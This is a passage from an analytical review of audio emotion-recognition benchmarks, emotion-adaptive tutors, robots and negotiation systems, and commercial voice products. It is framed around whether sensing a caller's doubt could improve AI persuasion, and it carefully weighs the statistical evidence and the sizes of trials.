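To score a model, researchers need recordings labeled with the correct emotion. One way to get them is to tell people which emotion to perform. For *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had each speaker record a short script in three assigned emotions. The script suits all three, so a model can't identify the emotion from the words. A reviewer kept only the clips that matched the assigned emotion.

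Speakers in spontaneous recordings aren't told which emotion to express, so annotators have to judge it. CMU-MOSEI, a collection of opinion monologues from online videos, has intensity ratings for six emotions. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) reduced these to one label per clip by taking the strongest. A speaker who sounds slightly sad, but a little more angry than sad, is therefore labeled only as angry.

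A third method uses synthetic speech. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent scenes and label each with the speaker's true emotion. A synthesizer produced the speech, and 12 people discarded clips that did not convey the intended emotion. In one scene, someone wishes a person they dislike a happy birthday in a perfunctory tone. The label is "neutral", though a real person in that position might well feel resentment.

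*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) uses acted speech because it produces pronounced changes in delivery while the speaker and the words stay the same. Spontaneous recordings are more realistic, but angry people often say angry things, so a model can score well by relying on the words rather than the delivery.

None of these labels records what the speaker felt. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) compared outward signs of emotion with people's own reports. Twenty people talked with a humanoid robot, and their faces often stayed serious even when they reported positive emotions. A language model's analysis of their words matched their reports better than facial emotion recognition did. The study did not test tone of voice, but callers can presumably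 keep their voices composed too.

### The dispute over inferring emotion

Psychologists disagree about how much anyone can infer about emotion from outward signs. Those in the tradition associated with Paul Ekman hold that people have a small set of basic emotions with characteristic expressions. Most benchmarks take their categories from this tradition. In support of this view, listeners identify performed emotions far more often than chance. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025), listeners correctly identified the emotion in real recordings of four acted emotions 70.8% of the time.

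Critics such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that expressions vary too much between people, situations and cultures to identify an emotion reliably. An angry caller may shout, go quiet or become coldly polite, and a raised voice may mean anger, excitement or a bad phone line. On this view, success at recognizing anger in actors' voices mainly shows that speakers and listeners share conventions for performing it. *Word-Aligned Prosody* similarly reports that the way people delivered their words depended more on who they were than on how severe their symptoms were.

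Defenders can answer that an imperfect signal may still be useful, especially in context. A sigh is easier to interpret if the caller has just heard the price. The critics' case is strongest against products that claim to detect feelings from the voice alone, and weaker against a persuasive system, which needs to predict what the caller will do next. A pause that often precedes a refusal is useful even if some callers pause because they are distracted. A developer who takes this view should label recordings with what callers went on to do, rather than with an assigned or perceived emotion, as the emotion benchmarks do.

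### When the words give no clue

High scores on emotion tests can be misleading because the words alone may show the emotion. OpenAI's GPT-audio reached 90.7% accuracy across six emotions on one of the collections of recordings that Jing and Laban used, but the actors in that collection spoke sentences written to express the target emotion. Scores are much lower on tests whose words don't reveal the emotion.

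Debaupte and colleagues tested six systems on 280 clips, split equally among seven emotions. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 44.3% right (95% interval 38.6% to 50.1%). A specialized product from the company Hume got 38.0%, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 got 27.9%. Random guessing would get 14.3%. There is no human score for comparison, because one reviewer checked the clips and kept only those whose emotion they found clear.

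The systems mostly erred by labeling emotional speech as neutral. They answered "neutral" for 45% of clips, although only one in seven was neutral, and gpt-realtime-2 did so for 70%. They recognized only 15% of fearful clips. Reducing the categories to positive, neutral and negative did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 66.2% on this easier task, but two-thirds of the clips were negative, so a system that always answered "negative" would have done as well.

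*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the emotion in existing recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 34.9% against 12.5% for random guessing. Adding the transcript raised its score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%. A neutral transcript contains no information about the speaker's emotion, so the drop suggests that adding the text made Qwen2.5-Omni rely less on the voice.

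The same benchmark includes laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. The best models identified 22.7% of the emotions, fewer than they would have by always choosing the most common one. A system like this would hardly help the persuader in the earlier example, who changes the argument when the caller sighs.

### When the words and the tone conflict

Corrêa and colleagues tested four openly available models on speech whose tone often conflicted with its words. They synthesized sentences such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, and told the models to ignore the meaning and judge only the tone. When the words named an emotion, the models chose that emotion in 80% to 100% of cases. Their accuracy on tone was 25% to 29%, about what they would get by always following the words, since the tone matched the words in one version out of four.

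The synthetic speech was part of the problem. People identified the intended tone in only 39% to 62% of the clips, depending on the synthesizer. But a conventional emotion classifier trained on acted recordings identified the tone in about half of them, so the clips contained usable cues that the language models did not use.

| Test | Random guessing | People | Best audio language model |
|---|---|---|---|
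| Neutral words, seven emotions (Debaupte and colleagues) | 14.3% | not measured | 44.3% |
| Neutral words, audio only (Chen and colleagues) | 12.5% | — | 34.9% |
| Laughs and sighs (Chen and colleagues) | 12.5% | — | 22.7% |
| Words that name an emotion (Corrêa and colleagues) | 25% | 39–62%, across all sentence types | 28.9% |
| Neutral words, synthetic speech (Corrêa and colleagues) | 25% | 39–62%, across all sentence types | 41.3% |

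Real speech contains milder conflicts between words and voice. Jing and Laban measured how far apart the emotions in the two were, using scales for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, in scripted emotional sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and the spontaneous monologues. In all three collections, models given audio were more likely to make an error when the mismatch was greater, although one of the three models tested, GLM-4-Voice, did not show this consistently.

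Simple classifiers trained on the same measurements did not have this difficulty, so Jing and Laban suspect that the language models combine the two sources badly. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because the classifiers were trained for this task, while the language models were only given instructions. They also cite research on human listeners in which tone often outweighed the words. The models studied by Corrêa and colleagues tended to give more weight to the words than to the tone. This is unhelpful for persuasion, because the tone of a reluctant "sure" is a better guide than the word itself, which is misleading.

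### Hearing a cue and acting on it

A newer benchmark, *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), tests what systems do with a cue. In September 2026, it tested 28 systems on 183 imagined calls. The words of a call stay fixed while the sound changes, and the right action usually changes too. For example, a debtor says, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." The system should take the payment if she speaks normally, but start a hardship review if she is sobbing.

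Mangla also gave the systems the exact transcript instead of the audio, as in the transcript arm of the four-arm trial. For each system, he measured how much better it chose with the audio than with the transcript, then subtracted the same difference for a chain that only reads a transcription. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 gained more from the audio than the words alone would explain. Only one of seven live voice products did, and neither OpenAI system did.

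On calls with an audible cue, the median system scored 0.34 out of 1, the same as the chain. Volunteers who played the calls as a browser game scored 0.61 on the ones they answered. The comparison is loose because the volunteers were told that the voice mattered but never saw the rules, while every system could read the rule on calls that stated one.

After a correction for guessing, the best four systems recognized the cues about as often as the volunteers did (0.77 versus 0.79). This is much better than Debaupte and colleagues' results would suggest, but many of the cues were background sounds or second voices, and most of the emotional ones were strong. By Mangla's estimate, perfect hearing would have added only 0.04 to these systems' scores, while perfect decisions would have added 0.28.

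With emotional cues, the four systems improved on the chain by 0.33 when the instructions said how to respond to them, but showed no detectable improvement otherwise. Giving a persuader audio may therefore not change its arguments unless its developer also specifies how to respond to a doubtful caller. The four-arm trial would need such instructions in every spoken arm, because without them the audio arm might show no benefit even if the model detected the doubt.

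Written descriptions of the voice also helped. On emotional calls without a stated rule, adding both a description and a rule raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 0.40 to 0.83. Mangla took the descriptions from the instructions used to generate the speech, so they were more accurate than a real sensor's would be. When a transcriber added its own emotion and sound labels, the chain's use of the audio improved by only about 0.06.

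These results come from one researcher's benchmark, the speech is mostly synthetic, and Mangla labels most of the analyses exploratory. An AI judge admitted 247 of the 309 clips without any person rating their cues, and it agreed with people on only a third of the clips that both rated. Some of the systems' apparent mistakes may be due to clips that don't sound as intended.

### Hesitation and doubt

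None of the emotion tests above has a category for doubt. Most also play each utterance on its own, which normally removes the silence before it, the main clue in the example of the city-centre charge. A model that scores well on basic emotions may still be poor at detecting doubt, since *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that performance in understanding speech depended heavily on the task.

Mangla's benchmark includes 12 calls with silence or disfluency (fillers, repetitions and broken-off phrases). The silence can come from a technical fault, such as a line dropping while someone is giving an address, so this group does not measure how well systems detect doubt.

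Mangla groups confusion and resignation with other "quiet states", such as slurring, sarcasm and tears over a debt. Even when the four leading systems correctly identified a quiet state, they did what the words suggested 52% of the time, compared with 6% for panic and other acute alarm. In one call, a customer who sounds confused asks, "What happens next with my claim?" Three of the four systems detected the confusion, but all three looked up the status of the claim instead of referring the customer for extra support.

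The human volunteers also found quiet states harder. They followed the words rather than the voice in 26% of their answers to quiet calls, compared with 7% for calls with acute alarm. The right response to a quiet call is also less obvious, since many confused customers may want only the status of their claim. Still, a caller who quietly says "I suppose so" is closer to resignation than to panic, so a persuasive system is likely to face the kind of cue that these systems tended to set aside in favor of the words.

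Gemini 3.7 Flash also tended to understate the emotion it heard. When Mangla asked it to describe the caller before acting, it called one sobbing speaker "stressed and weary". A model that understates sobbing this much could miss slight reluctance altogether.

Transcripts preserve little of a speaker's hesitation. The speech recognizer in Mangla's pipeline dropped all the added fillers and repetitions in 150 calls. A different recognizer kept the fillers, but the pipeline's decisions did not detectably change.

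A better test would use unscripted conversations and ask the speakers themselves to rate their agreement after each reply, as Moore and colleagues did. Researchers could then compare how well a model predicts those ratings from a transcript, from a transcript with pause lengths, and from the full audio. The differences would show what the voice adds.

### Languages, accents and speakers

These benchmarks are much less informative about which speakers the models misread. Every speaker in *VocalAffectBench* has a General American accent and is recorded against a quiet background. Peng and colleagues cover Chinese and English, but they use 21 synthetic voices, which are a poor substitute for the range of accents in real phone calls.

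Speech models may recognize emotion better in some languages than in others. In Mandarin and Japanese, pitch helps to distinguish words, so a model has to separate the pitch that identifies a word from the pitch that conveys a mood. *Prosodic ABX* (2026) compared how well people and speech models match patterns of pitch and stress. On Japanese pitch accent, native listeners made errors 9% of the time and the best model 19%. On English word stress, even the worst model did slightly better than native listeners, with 26% errors against 29%. The task did not involve emotion, but a model that makes mistakes about the pitch of words may also misjudge the speaker's emotion.

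The labels may also vary between languages. Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which listeners weighed voice and words differently depending on the language. An English-speaking annotator and a Japanese-speaking one could therefore disagree about the same reluctant "yes".

Individual speaking habits also cause errors. A system that compares each caller with the average will classify someone who always speaks softly as doubtful. Comparing her "sure" with her own earlier sentences would help, but a one-minute call contains few of them.

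### Predicting a user's experience from speech

A system could estimate how well the conversation is going instead of naming an emotion. *Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 49 English speakers, who each talked with three voice assistants. The first sounded warm, replied quickly and corrected its mistakes. The second sounded flat, had background noise and waited 4.5 seconds before replying. The third sounded irritable, kept cutting out and waited 9 seconds.

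After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers used their answers to label the experience positive, neutral or negative. The best standard classifier predicted this label from speech features with 76% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. In negative conversations, people spoke more quietly, their pitch varied more, and they talked for a smaller share of the time.

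However, the classifier may have detected which assistant people were using. Based on each participant's listed ratings, a rule that ignored the voice and labelled the first assistant positive, the second neutral and the third negative would have been right for 124 of the 147 conversations, or 84%. A nine-second delay changes the rhythm of a conversation whatever the user feels about it. Because the assistants differed in five ways, the experiment can't separate a response to the delay or noise from dissatisfaction.

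Voice features were only weakly linked to particular opinions. Trust, satisfaction and attractiveness had correlations of about −0.2 to −0.26 with features such as the spread of frequencies in the voice, and none of these correlations remained significant after a correction for the number of features tested. Ma and colleagues also do not describe keeping each person's recordings together when they split the data for training and testing, so accuracy could be lower for a new speaker.

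Ma and colleagues measured how people rated a whole conversation, which is easier to predict than whether one argument changed someone's mind. To show that the voice reveals dissatisfaction, they would need to predict differences in ratings between people who used the same assistant.

### What errors cost

How accurate a sensor must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose a correct reading adds G points of persuasion compared with using the transcript alone, and a wrong one loses L. With accuracy a, the average net gain is:

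N = aG − (1 − a)L

In an invented example, a correct reading adds 2 points (G), a wrong one loses 1 (L), and the sensor is right 60% of the time (a). The average gain is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. If a correct reading adds only 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, perhaps because callers resent being treated as upset, the average result at the same accuracy is a loss of 0.6 points. The sensor helps only if its accuracy exceeds L / (G + L), which is 33% in the first case and 75% in the second.

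The same sensor can help one group and harm another. Suppose a correct reading gains 2 points (G = 2) and a wrong one loses 3 (L = 3), and the sensor is right 70% of the time for callers with one accent and 50% for those with another. The system then gains an average of half a point per reading with the first group and loses half a point with the second. If the groups are equally large, the overall effect is zero.

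The formula treats every error alike, but a system that wrongly labels a voice "neutral" usually responds as it would have to a transcript. It misses a chance to gain G but doesn't lose L. The bias toward "neutral" that Debaupte and colleagues found therefore makes current models less useful, but also less likely to do harm.

False alarms do more harm, and they make up a larger share of all alarms when an emotion is rare. In *VocalAffectBench*, 78% of the clips that the systems labeled fearful were fearful, because fearful clips made up a seventh of the test. The systems caught 15% of the fearful clips and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the others. If those rates held for 10,000 callers of whom 200 were fearful, the systems would flag 30 people correctly and 68 wrongly, so only 31% of the alarms would be right. Even with G = 2 and L = 1, acting on them would do slightly more harm than good.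 Doubt is presumably far more common than fear among people hearing a sales pitch, which would make alarms for doubt more trustworthy, but a developer would need to measure their error rates before relying on them.

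## Systems that change their approach when the user's state changes

An imperfect reading of someone's state can still be worth acting on. Some of the best evidence comes from ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor. Its developers at the University of Pittsburgh compared versions that responded to doubt in students' answers with versions that ignored it. They measured learning, not persuasion, but none of the persuasion experiments described so far made this comparison.

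### A tutor that responds to doubt

ITSPOKE took each student through five problems in Newtonian physics, speaking in a synthetic voice and listening to the student's spoken answers. In one exchange, it asked what forces act on a man after he releases his keys, and the student answered "gravity" as though guessing. The tutor said this was right, then explained that gravity is the only force acting on the man and is also called his weight. A version that ignored uncertainty would have confirmed the answer and moved on. Both versions explained the material after a wrong answer, so sensing uncertainty changed the lesson only when a student was right but unsure. A caller's "I suppose so" can likewise express agreement without certainty.

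In *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) had an unseen person interpret each answer and label it as certain or uncertain. The tutor then chose its response automatically. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the researchers planned to find the better of two ways of responding to uncertainty, then test it again with software doing all the listening, to compare ideal and actual conditions.

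In *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2012) kept the hidden human but added a response to disengagement, such as boredom or irritation. If a bored student answered correctly, the tutor showed a chart of the student's progress and gave a short tip. If the answer was wrong, the tutor gave a tip and an easier fill-in-the-blank question. On earlier recordings, the hidden human's agreement with another annotator, corrected for chance, was 0.85 for whether an answer was correct, but only 0.62 for uncertainty and 0.55 for disengagement.

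Students took a 26-question test before and after the lessons. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

For example, a student who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of 50%. The table also includes a later experiment in which software processed the speech.

| Listener | What the tutor responded to | Average gain | Students |
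|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Correctness and uncertainty | 65% | 19 |
| Human | Correctness, uncertainty and disengagement | 58% | 19 |
| Human | Correctness only (earlier experiment) | 38% | 21 |
| Software | Correctness, uncertainty and disengagement | 53.2% | 23 |
| Software | Correctness and disengagement | 51.4% | 22 |
| Software | Correctness only | 46.6% | 22 |

With a human listening, responding to uncertainty was associated with a gain of 65% instead of 38%. For a student who started at the average of 53%, that means a final score of about 84% instead of about 71%. Forbes-Riley and Litman call this comparison tenuous because the two groups took part in different experiments, although the students were similar and had similar starting scores. They also removed one student from each of the 2012 groups, in each case one whose score had fallen. But within the earlier experiment, an adaptive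 group also learned significantly more than the non-adaptive one (p = 0.001).

Adding a response to disengagement did not increase learning. The 7-point difference between 65% and 58% could easily be due to chance. With the added response, motivation rose slightly more among students who were often disengaged, but less among the others.

### When software did the listening

In *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts to User Affective States*, Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014) replaced the human with a speech recognizer and two classifiers. The classifiers used vocal cues, the recognized words and conversational context to label every answer for uncertainty and disengagement. Earlier versions of the classifiers had scored 68% and 69% on the F-measure, which combines the share of cases a classifier detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

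The full adaptive version averaged a gain 6.6 points higher than the version that responded only to correctness, a difference of about 3 points on the final test. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the 6.6-point difference is about −7 to 20. The experiment had no version that responded to uncertainty alone, but Forbes-Riley and Litman report that an earlier fully automated version of that kind improved learning.

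Responding to both states was associated with an advantage of 20 points when a human listened and 6.6 points when software did. The advantage may have been smaller with software because software detects doubt less well than people do, but the difference could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from roughly −5 to 32 points.

Even a real decline could have causes other than worse emotion sensing. The software also had to recognize the words and decide whether each answer was correct. When it mistook a correct answer for a wrong one, the non-adaptive tutor would also have explained the material again. Students in the comparison group may therefore have received some of the extra teaching that the adaptive version was meant to provide.

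The automated tutor's results also differed between men and women. Men's average gain was 38.7% without adaptation, 62.2% when the tutor responded to disengagement and 58.8% when it responded to both states. Women's average gains were 54.6%, 40.6% and 47.5% respectively, with no significant differences among the three. Litman and Forbes-Riley conclude that adaptation helped men, but this is well supported only for the disengagement version. The result for the combined version came from seven men and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.066).

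When a human listened for uncertainty, women were the ones who had benefited, and from only one of the two ways of responding to it. *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2009) also found that less knowledgeable students learned best from one adaptive version but preferred the other. Men and women may respond to different kinds of help, as the researchers suggest, but with groups this small, the pattern could change again in the next experiment. The mismatch between learning and preference is a more general warning against judging an adaptive system by how much people like it.

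### Better timing or more teaching

The adaptive tutor not only timed its explanations well but also gave more of them, because it explained every uncertain correct answer as well as every wrong one. Students may have learned more simply because they received more teaching. In a close parallel from persuasion, AI systems that made more factual claims tended to change opinions more.

Researchers could separate the two possible causes by giving a comparison group the same number of extra explanations at random points. This group would serve the same purpose as the borrowed-signals arm in the four-arm trial. The Pittsburgh team's original experiment included both a normal control version and one called "random", presumably for this purpose. The 38% figure comes from a single non-adaptive version, so it cannot show whether timing mattered.

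Some evidence suggests that untargeted help works. Forbes-Riley and Litman cite a study in which progress reports and learning tips at the end of each problem improved learning, engagement and satisfaction without any attempt to detect disengagement. But they cite other work in which such help failed when given after every student turn. A system that can't sense doubt might therefore do well by offering help at sensible intervals.

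It is also unclear how much the voice contributed. The human listener heard the students' words as well as their tone, and the software used both. A transcript could preserve the doubt in an answer like "um, maybe gravity?" Speaking may make such clues more common. LearnLab's *Student Uncertainty* cites research in which students spontaneously explained their reasoning much more often in spoken than in typed tutoring. No version of ITSPOKE received the words without the vocal cues, so the experiments test the value of responding to uncertainty, however it was detected.

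A persuader would face two further difficulties. ITSPOKE had the right answer and could treat uncertainty about it as a gap in knowledge, but a caller who doubts the city-centre charge may understand it and dislike it, in which case an explanation would not address the objection. ITSPOKE also had five problems over which to help a student. Forbes-Riley and Litman describe another tutor whose responses to frustration, boredom and confusion helped less knowledgeable students only after several sessions and never helped more knowledgeable ones. A sales call may end before any similar benefit appears.

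### Changing a reply partway through

ITSPOKE waited for the student to finish speaking before it adapted. *Aura*, the webcam-based system described earlier, can change the style of a reply while delivering it. If someone looks confused, for instance, it can start giving examples.

Schuchert and Holz tested *Aura* with 20 people, each of whom also used GPT-4o and an unmodified version of Llama 3, the language model *Aura* runs on. Participants had to learn to distinguish pairs of concepts that people often confuse, in subjects such as statistics, moral philosophy and typography. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, asked the system questions until they felt ready, sorted four new examples and rated their understanding again.

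| | Aura | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in self-rated understanding | 59% | 54% | 41% |
| Examples sorted correctly | 89.3% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| Time spent with the system | 73 seconds | 93 seconds | 100 seconds |

Participants felt that they had learned more with *Aura* than with Llama 3 (p = 0.028), but they were no better at sorting the examples. Everyone scored close to 90%, which left little room for improvement. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly across the three systems (p = 0.167). Schuchert and Holz also report about 25 measures, so even if two systems were equally good, one or two measures would probably reach p < 0.05 by chance.

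The reduction in time is much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 against Llama 3), but it may have little to do with sensing. All three systems displayed their replies one character at a time, apparently 0.05 seconds apart. A reply 400 characters shorter would therefore have finished 20 seconds sooner, which is the whole difference in time between *Aura* and GPT-4o. One of *Aura*'s five styles condenses the material, and participants praised it for being concise but complained that GPT-4o gave too much detail.

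Schuchert and Holz argue that *Aura* works as a single loop and that removing any part would turn it back into the unmodified model. But the component that changes the style could work without a camera, either by switching styles at random or by following a recording of another participant's face. The second option would serve as a study arm with borrowed signals.

*Aura*'s rules for choosing a style also came from simulated users. GPT-4o wrote 24,929 imaginary learning sessions, which the researchers used to estimate how people move between engagement, confusion, frustration and boredom, and which responses help. This is a practical way to start when real data are scarce. But the rules reflect a language model's predictions of how people react, and an experiment with 20 people is too small to reveal most of the errors in those predictions.

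None of the participants noticed *Aura* adapting. Eleven ranked it first, although one found its analogies "weird". Going unnoticed would probably help a persuader, since people may resist if they realize that a system is responding to their doubts. But because participants did not notice the adaptation, they could not correct *Aura* when it misread their faces.

### Robots that respond to emotion or try to evoke it

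*Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) describes AffectLoop, a system that tracks the emotional states of both a robot and its user. At each turn, it uses a dictionary of word ratings to score how positive, intense and in control the user's words sound, and it reads the user's face through the robot's camera. It scores the robot's last reply with the same dictionary and classifies the emotion in the robot's movements. GPT-4.1-nano receives these scores with the user's words and writes a supportive reply of up to 15 words. The robot converts speech to text first, so the system does not use tone of voice.

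The comparison was better designed than *Aura*'s. The other version used the same robot, model and instructions but left out the emotional states, so the comparison comes close to testing the effect of sensing itself. Each participant talked with both versions for five minutes, in random order, and rated them from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.10 with the emotional states and 4.75 without. The rating for how supportive the replies seemed rose most, from 4.80 to 5.35.

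However, the study had only five participants, and Pang and colleagues report no significance tests. If one person changes a rating by one point, the average for that question moves by 0.2. The version without emotional states led by that much on seeming human, understanding the user and listening actively. These deficits mean very little, and the same caution applies to most of the gains.

Pang and colleagues also analysed how users' words changed during the conversations. After a negative turn, the user's next turn was less negative 100% of the time with the emotional states and 72% of the time without them. Some improvement is likely in either case, because an unusually negative remark tends to be followed by a milder one. Across all turns, users' words became slightly more negative with the emotional states and slightly more positive without them. The system under test also used the dictionary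 that produced these scores, so errors in it would have affected both the robot's replies and the measure of their success.

Dragut and colleagues tested a robot that tried to evoke a particular emotion in the user. Its language model had instructions to discuss a topic in a way that would evoke that emotion without naming it, and to stop after five exchanges or once it judged that it had succeeded. Every three turns, a separate prompt assessed the user's emotion from their words. It is unclear whether that assessment influenced the robot's next reply.

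In the first conversation, the emotion the robot tried to evoke varied among the 20 participants and was usually negative or surprising. Afterwards, they reported a wide range of emotions, most often attention, calmness and sadness. In the second conversation, the robot tried to make all of them happy, and 12 said they felt happy at the end. Before the experiment, most had described themselves as calm or attentive, and none as happy.

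The researchers present this as a success for the happiness strategy, but they had no comparison group. A pleasant chat about a pet might have cheered people up even if the robot had not been instructed to make them happy. The happy conversation also always came second, when participants had got used to the robot and were perhaps relieved that it had stopped trying to disgust them with subjects such as carcasses. Even if all 12 became happy because of the robot, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

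When the robot forced a joke or misjudged the mood, people gave one-word answers, said they didn't know what to say or changed the subject. When they were frustrated, it sometimes failed to steer the conversation somewhere more constructive. A salesperson who missed those signs would lose the customer. Lack of access to tone doesn't fully explain the robot's failures, because it did too little with the signs of disengagement in people's words, such as one-word answers.

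### Negotiation with mostly simulated evidence

*PRISMA* (Kajare, Priya and colleagues, 2026) is closer to persuasion because it is designed to negotiate job offers and the division of camping supplies in text. At every turn, it identifies the user's emotion from a list of 12, explains its cause, works out how the user might see the situation differently and picks one of 12 strategies before writing a reply. In one example, a job candidate who asked for 90,000 worries about a salary of 60,000. PRISMA identifies concern and disappointment, chooses "positive framing" and proposes bonuses linked to promotion.

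The researchers trained and tested PRISMA on dialogues written by ChatGPT, 840 about jobs and 1,648 about camping. PRISMA beat the strongest alternative, a model trained on the same preferences with a different method, on automatic scores. In the job dialogues, it scored 0.842 for emotional appropriateness, compared with the alternative's 0.814. When the researchers removed the steps that identify and interpret the user's emotion, that score fell to 0.782, and consistency with the intended strategy fell from 0.823 to 0.702.

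So the emotional reasoning does affect what the system writes, but it may not lead to better deals. During training, the researchers counted reasoning as good if it led to a reply close to the one in the ChatGPT dialogue, and as bad if the reply was very different. PRISMA therefore learned to negotiate like the character ChatGPT had written. It could not learn whether a real candidate would accept less after a sympathetic remark or see through it.

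In the study, three human evaluators each played the user in 25 conversations and then rated them from 1 to 5. For bargaining in the job negotiations, they gave PRISMA an average of 4.36 and the strongest alternative 4.18. The evaluation covered six systems and two tasks, so if the 75 conversations were spread evenly, each average is based on about six conversations. The evaluators had no job or salary at stake.

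Another problem is that the two systems offer different terms in a published pair of sample dialogues. PRISMA tells the candidate that it understands their disappointment, but it also offers a company car, a bonus plan and faster promotion. The alternative system offers 60,000, says that a car may be possible and tells the candidate to accept. Most people would probably prefer the first negotiation even without the sympathy. A fair test would keep the terms the same and change only whether the system responds to emotion. It would also record whether the candidate accepts and what the deal costs the employer, which a rating of the conversation doesn't measure.

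Kajare and colleagues designed PRISMA to help reach agreements that benefit both sides, and they say that such a system must not pressure or manipulate people. They acknowledge that their automatic measures can't replace results from users, and they call controlled user studies an important next step.

### How many people a persuasion trial would need

None of these systems tried to change an opinion or sell something by responding to tone of voice. A trial that did would probably be looking for a small effect, given how little personal information added in the large UK experiments. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

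n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, in points on a 0–100 scale. The residual standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's final ratings vary after adjusting for their starting ratings. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two-sided 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection used in earlier examples. The table assumes a σ of 15, which is more optimistic than the earlier 20.

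| Difference to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 3,500 |
| 2 points | about 880 |
| 3 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 140 |
| 12 points | about 25 |

Even with this lower σ, an experiment with 24 people per arm, the size of Moore and colleagues' audio group, can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. A benefit that large from emotion sensing would be more than twice the AI's lead over elite debaters in text.

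About 20 students per group were enough for the tutoring experiments with a human listener because the apparent effect was so large. The automated tutor's advantage was smaller, at 6.6 points. A reliable test of it would have needed about 190 students per group, but the researchers had 22 or 23.

Statistically significant results from small experiments can also mislead. Suppose emotion sensing really adds 2 points and researchers test it with 24 people per arm. They would have about a 7% chance of a significant result, which would require a difference of at least 8.5 points. A published success would therefore exaggerate the benefit at least fourfold. About one in ten significant results would point in the wrong direction, suggesting that sensing does harm.

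*Aura* and AffectLoop had each person try every version, which removes much of the variation between people and makes effects easier to detect with few participants. This is harder to do with persuasion. Someone whom one version has persuaded to support the city-centre charge will already hold that view when they try the next. Researchers would have to use a different topic each time, and differences between topics would add variation.

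Sensing also changes only some conversations, which dilutes its average effect. In the 2012 tutoring experiment, students sounded uncertain in 15.3% of their turns. Suppose a fifth of callers show detectable doubt, and responding to it raises their agreement by 5 points. The average benefit across all callers is then 1 point, and a two-arm trial would need about 7,000 people to detect it.

A more efficient design would run the sensor on every call but randomize only the callers it flags as doubtful. Half of these callers would get the special response, and the rest would get whatever the system would have said anyway. Detecting the 5-point difference would then take about 280 flagged callers, or 1,400 calls in total.

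Randomizing the special response among flagged callers would show whether it helps them, but not whether flagging them was necessary. If the response is to ask what still bothers the caller, for example, it might work just as well on people who sound content. To find out, the researchers would also have to randomize the response among unflagged callers and compare its benefit in the two groups, which would take about twice as many flagged callers. If the benefits were equal, the system could ask everyone the question and do without the sensor.

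## Emotion-aware voice products and their effects on users

Developers can already buy voice systems that react to how a person sounds, and some have controls that would make a trial of emotion sensing easier to run. When a product reports the emotion it detects, for example as a score for doubt, the developer can write a rule for how the system should respond and then check whether the rule worked. In other products, the model adjusts to tone on its own, and the developer sees only its replies.

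### Hume's emotion scores

Hume AI, a start-up founded by the psychologist Alan Cowen, sells models that measure expression. The models draw on what Cowen calls semantic space theory, which places expressions along many dimensions instead of sorting them into a few basic emotions. In Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, an investment firm's profile of the company, the investor Andy Weissman says the method covers the tune and rhythm of speech as well as "umms" and "ahhs".

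Hume designed its Empathic Voice Interface, launched in 2024, to score each thing a user says for dozens of expressions and pass the scores to the language model with the transcript. One is doubt, which the emotion tests described earlier leave out. A high doubt score means the voice resembles voices that people describe as doubtful, but it does not necessarily mean the caller will refuse. It is also unclear how accurately Hume detects doubt.

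Explicit emotion scores make it fairly easy to build the cruder version of the borrowed-signals arm, which adds another caller's emotion labels to the transcript. This version works only if the language model receives the scores and not the audio.

In January 2026, Google DeepMind signed a licensing agreement with the voice AI firm Hume and agreed to hire its CEO, Alan Cowen, and several of its top engineers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, which cites a report in Wired. Google has not bought Hume, and eWEEK's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reported that Hume would continue independently under new leadership and that it projected revenue of $100 million for the year.

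By September, Cowen was co-writing Google's product announcements. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) presents two text-to-speech models as Google's most expressive audio models yet. The announcement concerns how a system sounds, and is not evidence that Google has built Hume's methods for detecting a listener's emotions into Gemini.

### Google's affective dialog setting

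Google's own emotion feature, called affective dialog, is older than the deal. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* claims that the feature lets models "understand and respond appropriately to users' emotional expressions". In October 2026, Google's *Live API capabilities guide* described it more modestly as adapting the response style to the expression and tone of the input.

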